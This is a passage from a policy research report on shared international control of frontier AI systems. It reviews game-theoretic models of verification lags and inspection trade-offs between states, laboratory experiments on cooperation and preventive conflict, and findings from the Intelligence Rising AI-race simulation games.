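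Inspectors who knew which model was running might still not know what it could do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Partners in a shared system could therefore agree on a capability limit but be unable to tell whether a model had crossed it.

### What a hidden head start does to restraint

Fudenberg and Koh's main model, in which two firms choose between racing and keeping pace with safety, assumes that each can see and match the other's speed at once. In an extension, they suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*, until it releases its AI system. A firm that secretly switches from the safe speed *g* to full speed is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead by the time its rival finds out. With a one-year lag and *g* of 0.5, that lead equals six months of progress at full speed. The rival can then race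 too, but it never catches up if both go at full speed.

The effect of the lag depends on the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster might strike once AI passes the safety threshold. Take the numbers from the earlier example, with a constant hazard. Keeping pace is worth 14.3 times a firm's current yearly profit. Cheating is worth

(1 − *x*)/(0.02 + λ) + *x*/(0.04 + λ), where *x* = e^(−(0.02 + λ)*L*).

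The first part is profit before the rival finds out, and the second is profit afterwards. Setting the total equal to 14.3 gives the longest lag at which both firms still prefer to keep pace.

| Hazard λ | Longest lag that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.030 | None, because restraint fails even without secrecy |
| 0.031 | About 9 months |
| 0.035 | About 4 years |
| 0.040 | About 9 years |
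| 0.050 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore affects the outcome only at moderate levels of danger. Firms race when the danger is slight and hold back when it is severe, no matter how much they can see. In this example, a six-month lag matters only if the hazard is between 0.030 and about 0.031, because a three-month lead adds little to a firm's profits. The result would be very different if a three-month lead let a firm dominate its rival permanently, but the model doesn't allow for that.

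Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators who track their internal research. In a shared AI system, staff from the other partner countries could do the same job, as long as the host state let them stay.

More openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can never restart once they stop, and that learn of each other's stop only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, both may race forever, since neither can count on the other to stop soon enough after it does. If the delay is short, every race ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, though very fast detection makes stopping safe again.

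### When inspection is itself a threat

A government can end most doubts about its conduct by letting inspectors in everywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own country win a war. Sometimes no level of access is transparent enough for the inspecting state while keeping the inspected state secure.

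In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Without inspections, the first state keeps to a deal if

δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ δλG − *k*.

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is now the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it. S is the largest reward the deal can offer, G is what the cheat gains if it succeeds, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

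Suppose the two states have 10 to divide over time. Without a deal, the state that might cheat gets 2, its rival gets 6, and they waste the other 2 on weapons or war. A deal can therefore give the first state up to 2 more. If it armed successfully it would get 8, so G is 6. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and *k* = 0.05, the deal holds if the rival has at least a 19% chance per period of detecting cheating.

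If the chance of success rises above about 34% per period, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheater is too likely to succeed before anyone responds. A host state's police could take over a data centre within a day, so partners who checked once a month would probably be too late, however thorough their checks were.

Inspections raise τ, but they may also shrink S. If what the inspectors learned raised their country's expected payoff from a conflict to 7.5, up from 6, that country would accept no less than 7.5 from a deal, leaving the inspected state a reward of only 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the deal would not hold even if inspectors were certain to catch cheating.

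Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods:

- After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that it was not hiding weapons but feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count.
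- During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

An AI data centre could be even more sensitive than a military base. Inspectors might learn how to attack it, as they would at a missile site, and also how to train a better model. In a shared system the partners would already know many of these secrets, so inspection would reveal less. But the host's own laboratories and military computers, where it would be most likely to prepare a seizure, would remain secret.

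In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) fears a vicious circle in which a government restricts access to protect its secrets and its rival becomes less certain that the government is obeying the rules. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first government more nervous. Better analysis may not break the circle, because a tool that can detect a forbidden training run from power records can also reveal a laboratory's research schedule.

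He recalls the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and no scientific calculation could settle how much doubt to accept. The two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

Daley also thinks a state that expects its lead to become decisive would not join a monitoring scheme, because early warning would help only its rival. Monitoring is most attractive when both sides doubt that a lead will last. As the expected advantage grows, an agreement needs inspection more, but the leader becomes less willing to allow it.

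Some researchers hope technology can remove the trade-off. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. In this way, both sides would learn from the Oxford proposal's jointly trusted data centre only whether the operator had obeyed the rules. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited tasks, but considers it unproven that such tools would withstand a hostile government.

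In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or digital watermarks. This might help partners notice if a host turned a shared civilian system to military use, unless the host left off the markings.

Politics can also change what governments will accept. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. A deal that looks impossible under today's leaders might therefore become possible under their successors, though the reverse could also happen.

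### How the prize and the warning time combine

The four views of shared control make different assumptions about how large the advantage would be and how soon others would notice a seizure or a secret race.

| | Others notice in time to respond | Others notice too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Small or temporary advantage** | Ordinary retaliation is enough. Mutual restraint can last, and a shared system needs only modest safeguards. | A cheat gains a lead but cannot keep others down. Mutual restraint can last if both sides fear an accident enough. |
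| **Large and lasting advantage** | Partners can disable the system before it becomes decisive. This favours built-in safeguards, backed by the threat of sabotage. | Nobody can respond. This favours the pessimists, and gives the strongest state a reason to seek a secure lead of its own. |

How a state seizes the system affects both the size of its advantage and whether its partners notice. Expelling the other partners from a data centre gives the host the most control, but they know about it the same day. Copying the weights may go unnoticed for years, but it does not shut the others out. The pessimists' case is therefore weaker for either kind of seizure than it would be for one that was both secret and complete.

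A patient state could copy the weights, train a better model at a hidden site and expel its partners only when it had finished. The partners would see the expulsion, but by then seeing it would help them little. To prevent this, they would have to detect either the theft or the training. The training should be easier to detect than the theft as long as a better model takes more chips than a state can hide.

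## How people behave in experiments and simulation games

The models of seizure and restraint assume that governments work out which option benefits them most and then choose it. Experimenters have tested parts of those models by having students play simplified versions for money. Officials, company staff and students have also acted out AI races in simulation games, which are closer to the subject but much less controlled.

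### Cooperation in repeated games

Laboratory experiments simulate long relationships with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two people play through computers, and after each round the game continues with a fixed probability. A 75% chance of another round should affect a player's calculations in the same way as a discount factor of 0.75. When a game ends, the players change partners and start again.

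Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. The table gives their estimates of how many players cooperate in the first round of one such game. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. In theory, cooperation can last in this game if the chance of another round is at least one in three.

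| Chance of another round | Players in their first game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and give little thought to the future. With practice, they learn that cooperation benefits them only if the game is likely to continue, and the gap between the top and bottom rows grows from about 13 percentage points to 61. Governments that shared a frontier AI system would have little practice at it, so the beginners' results in the first column may better predict how they would start.

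Meeting the theoretical threshold does not ensure cooperation. Across all the experiments, 53% of players in their fifteenth game opened by cooperating if the game met the threshold, compared with 17% if it did not.

One reason is that the threshold ignores how much a player loses by trusting the wrong person. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma the threshold was 50%, so cooperation can last if there is a 75% chance of another round. A player who thinks the partner will either cooperate until betrayed or defect from the start should cooperate if the chance of a cooperative partner seems to be at least 20%. If a player who cooperates alone gets −5 instead of 0, the threshold stays at 50%, but that chance must now seem to be at least 60%. Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that, among players in their seventh game, about 56% would cooperate when the payoff for cooperating alone is 0 and 33%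 when it is −5.

A shared AI system could therefore pass the theoretical test and still fail because its members feared being locked out.

Most players were willing to punish a partner who defected, as the theory assumes. In 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers identified strategies, most players followed one of three: always defecting, copying the partner's last move, or cooperating until the first betrayal and then defecting for good. Cooperation tends to collapse towards the end of a game if players know which round is the last. Governments that all expected superintelligence in a particular year might likewise stop cooperating in the years just before it.

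About 73% of the people in the pooled data took part in experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped run. The two economists report that their main results also hold in other researchers' data.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

Players in those experiments could always retaliate in the next round, and neither became stronger than the other. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) removed both protections to test Fearon's model of preventive war on 72 students.

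In each pair, student A offered B a share of a resource worth $1 a round, and B could accept or fight. Fighting cost each of them 20 cents, and the winner kept the whole resource for the rest of the game. B had a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first round but a 30% chance after that. Half the students played with a 30% chance of another round and half with a 70% chance.

With the longer future, B should fight at once whatever A offers, because fighting earns B $2.13 on average. B would earn only $1.56 by taking the entire resource in the first round and then accepting the poor terms that a stronger A would offer. With the shorter future, B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

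Each group played the full set of games twice. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer.

| Offers | Shorter future (30%) | Longer future (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the longer future made no difference the first time through. The second time, it raised the rejection rate by 12 percentage points, but a rise that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence is stronger for offers of 70 cents or more, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast. The gap for those offers was 26 points the second time, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

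The students followed the theory only loosely. With the longer future, 39% of those who received a generous offer the second time through accepted it, although under the model all of them should have fought. Some of the fighting under the shorter future happened simply because A often offered too little. The average offer was 63 cents, ten cents below what B should have accepted.

Tingley also ran the longer version with undergraduates taking a game theory course. Those who had heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. This is weak evidence that strategic training makes people more willing to fight.

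In Tingley's experiment, an early fight used up only a fifth of one round's resource, while the coming shift in power was large, at 40 percentage points. These conditions resemble a host state locking out its partners more than a war between nuclear powers.

### When winning lasts

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a choice closer to that between sharing a system and seizing it. They had pairs of students, 72 in all, at the University of California, Los Angeles, divide a prize of 100 points each round. Each student first paid 30 points, which stood for the cost of arms, and then chose "split" or "flip".

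If both chose to split, each received half the prize every round and kept paying for arms, netting 20 points. If either chose to flip, they fought. The fight destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize, and a random draw decided who took the rest. From then on, the winner received all 100 points a round without paying for arms, and the loser received nothing. The students chose once per game, so they could not settle first and fight later.

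| Chance of another round | Average payoff if both split | Average payoff if they fight | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The share of students who chose to fight more than doubled when the game was likely to last longer, which is the reversal that pessimists predict. Most of the increase came when fighting became the better choice on average. Raising the chance of another round from 50% to 75% increased the average gain from fighting from 15 points to 75, but the share who fought barely changed.

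Pairs settled less often than the individual choices might suggest because one student could start a fight alone. Even in the single-round game, where only 27% of students wanted to fight, about half the pairs fought. If nine partners each independently had a 27% chance of starting a fight, only about 6% of groups would stay at peace. In a real shared system, though, most partners would be unable to seize it.

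Fighting had the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of another round exceeded one in three, so the experiment mainly tested whether students would notice. Many did not notice, or did not want the risk. Only 39 of the 72 chose to fight more often at both a 50% and a 75% chance of another round than at 0%. Five never fought and three always did.

The high cost of armed peace matters most. Arms used up 60% of the prize in every round, whereas a fight destroyed 30% of it once. By McBride and Skaperdas's formula, fighting pays if the chance of another round exceeds

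destruction/(arms + destruction) = 30/(60 + 30) = 1/3.

If arms took only 10 points in total, the threshold would rise to 30/(10 + 30), or 75%. Guards and inspectors for a shared AI system would probably cost much less than 60% of what the system was worth, so this version may be closer to the real choice. The cost could rise again if governments also built up their armies in case the arrangement failed.

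The experiment also fixed in advance how much damage fighting would do. *The Costs of Conflict*, a follow-up study, argues that cooperation becomes more likely if better-armed opponents do more damage when they fight. This gives some support to the designers of shared systems, who want a seizure to destroy much of what the host hopes to gain.

### Acting out an AI race

Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, conceived Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Teams of players represent governments and AI companies. Over several turns, they decide what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences.

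*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It describes races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these tended to come late, and some players then defected. Teams also struggled to reconcile the interests of companies with those of countries.

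The late agreements are worrying because they have to hold when a team may already be close to a decisive advantage. But some players may have defected because the workshop was ending. Players who know the session is nearly over face no retaliation afterwards, like players in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

The results may also reflect what the designers already believed. The stated aims of CSER's *Intelligence Rising* include making the risks of very powerful AI "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students of AI governance, teaching lessons from existing research, and studying how these people think about the problem. These aims can conflict, because if the rules and facilitators teach players that races end badly, a game in which a race ends badly is not independent evidence that real races would.

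The results also depend on who plays and who runs the game. People who join a workshop on AI futures may take superintelligence more seriously than most heads of government do. This could make them more careful about accidents, but also quicker to treat a rival's lead as a threat to their country's existence. The facilitators decide how fast the technology advances and whether an attack succeeds, and different decisions could lead the same players to show restraint instead of racing.

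The games can still reveal problems that a payoff table leaves out. For example, a company may refuse to follow its government's strategy, or players may discover that their agreement didn't define a violation. The games cannot show how often governments would race, because the evidence comes from facilitators' observations, not from comparing groups that played under different rules. Players in the tabletop exercises in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sabotaged each other's projects, but these were rival projects, not a jointly controlled system.

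### How far the results apply to governments

The laboratory experiments are better evidence of what changes behaviour than of how often governments would fight. Tingley calls it an open question whether results from students apply to political leaders, and suggests that military officers might respond differently, but he sees no clear reason why leaders would react to a longer future in the opposite way. His students also tended to be liberal, and earlier research found that conservatives were more willing to support preventive war. A more conservative group might therefore fight more often in both versions of the game without changing the difference between the two.

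The small stakes are a more serious limitation. Average earnings in the two conflict experiments ranged from $17 to $34, and McBride and Skaperdas gave their students enough points at the start so that a run of losses wouldn't bankrupt them. A government that lost a struggle over superintelligence might lose its independence. That prospect could make leaders more reluctant to gamble, but they would also lose more by trusting a partner who defected, and students were less willing to cooperate when that loss was larger.

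Students also knew exactly how likely they were to win and how long their advantage would last. A government considering a seizure would have to guess both. Overconfident leaders might attempt one when the true odds did not justify it, and doubtful leaders might hold back when they did.

Governments can negotiate treaties, admit inspectors and appeal to a third party, which students in the conflict experiments could not do. The students also faced changing partners, while diplomats have years to build a relationship. A change of government can end that relationship suddenly, however. Tingley proposed testing whether conversation or institutions could prevent the early fights, since theory suggests that talk alone may not overcome a commitment problem.

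None of these experiments included the safeguards proposed for a shared AI system. Researchers could add a kill switch to McBride and Skaperdas's game by giving every fight some chance of permanently destroying the prize, so that both students lost their 30 points and earned nothing more. With a 75% chance of another round, splitting would be the better choice on average if the switch destroyed the prize in more than about 41% of fights. Some students might still fight, since 27% did so in the single-round game even though fighting cut their average payoff from 20 points to 5.
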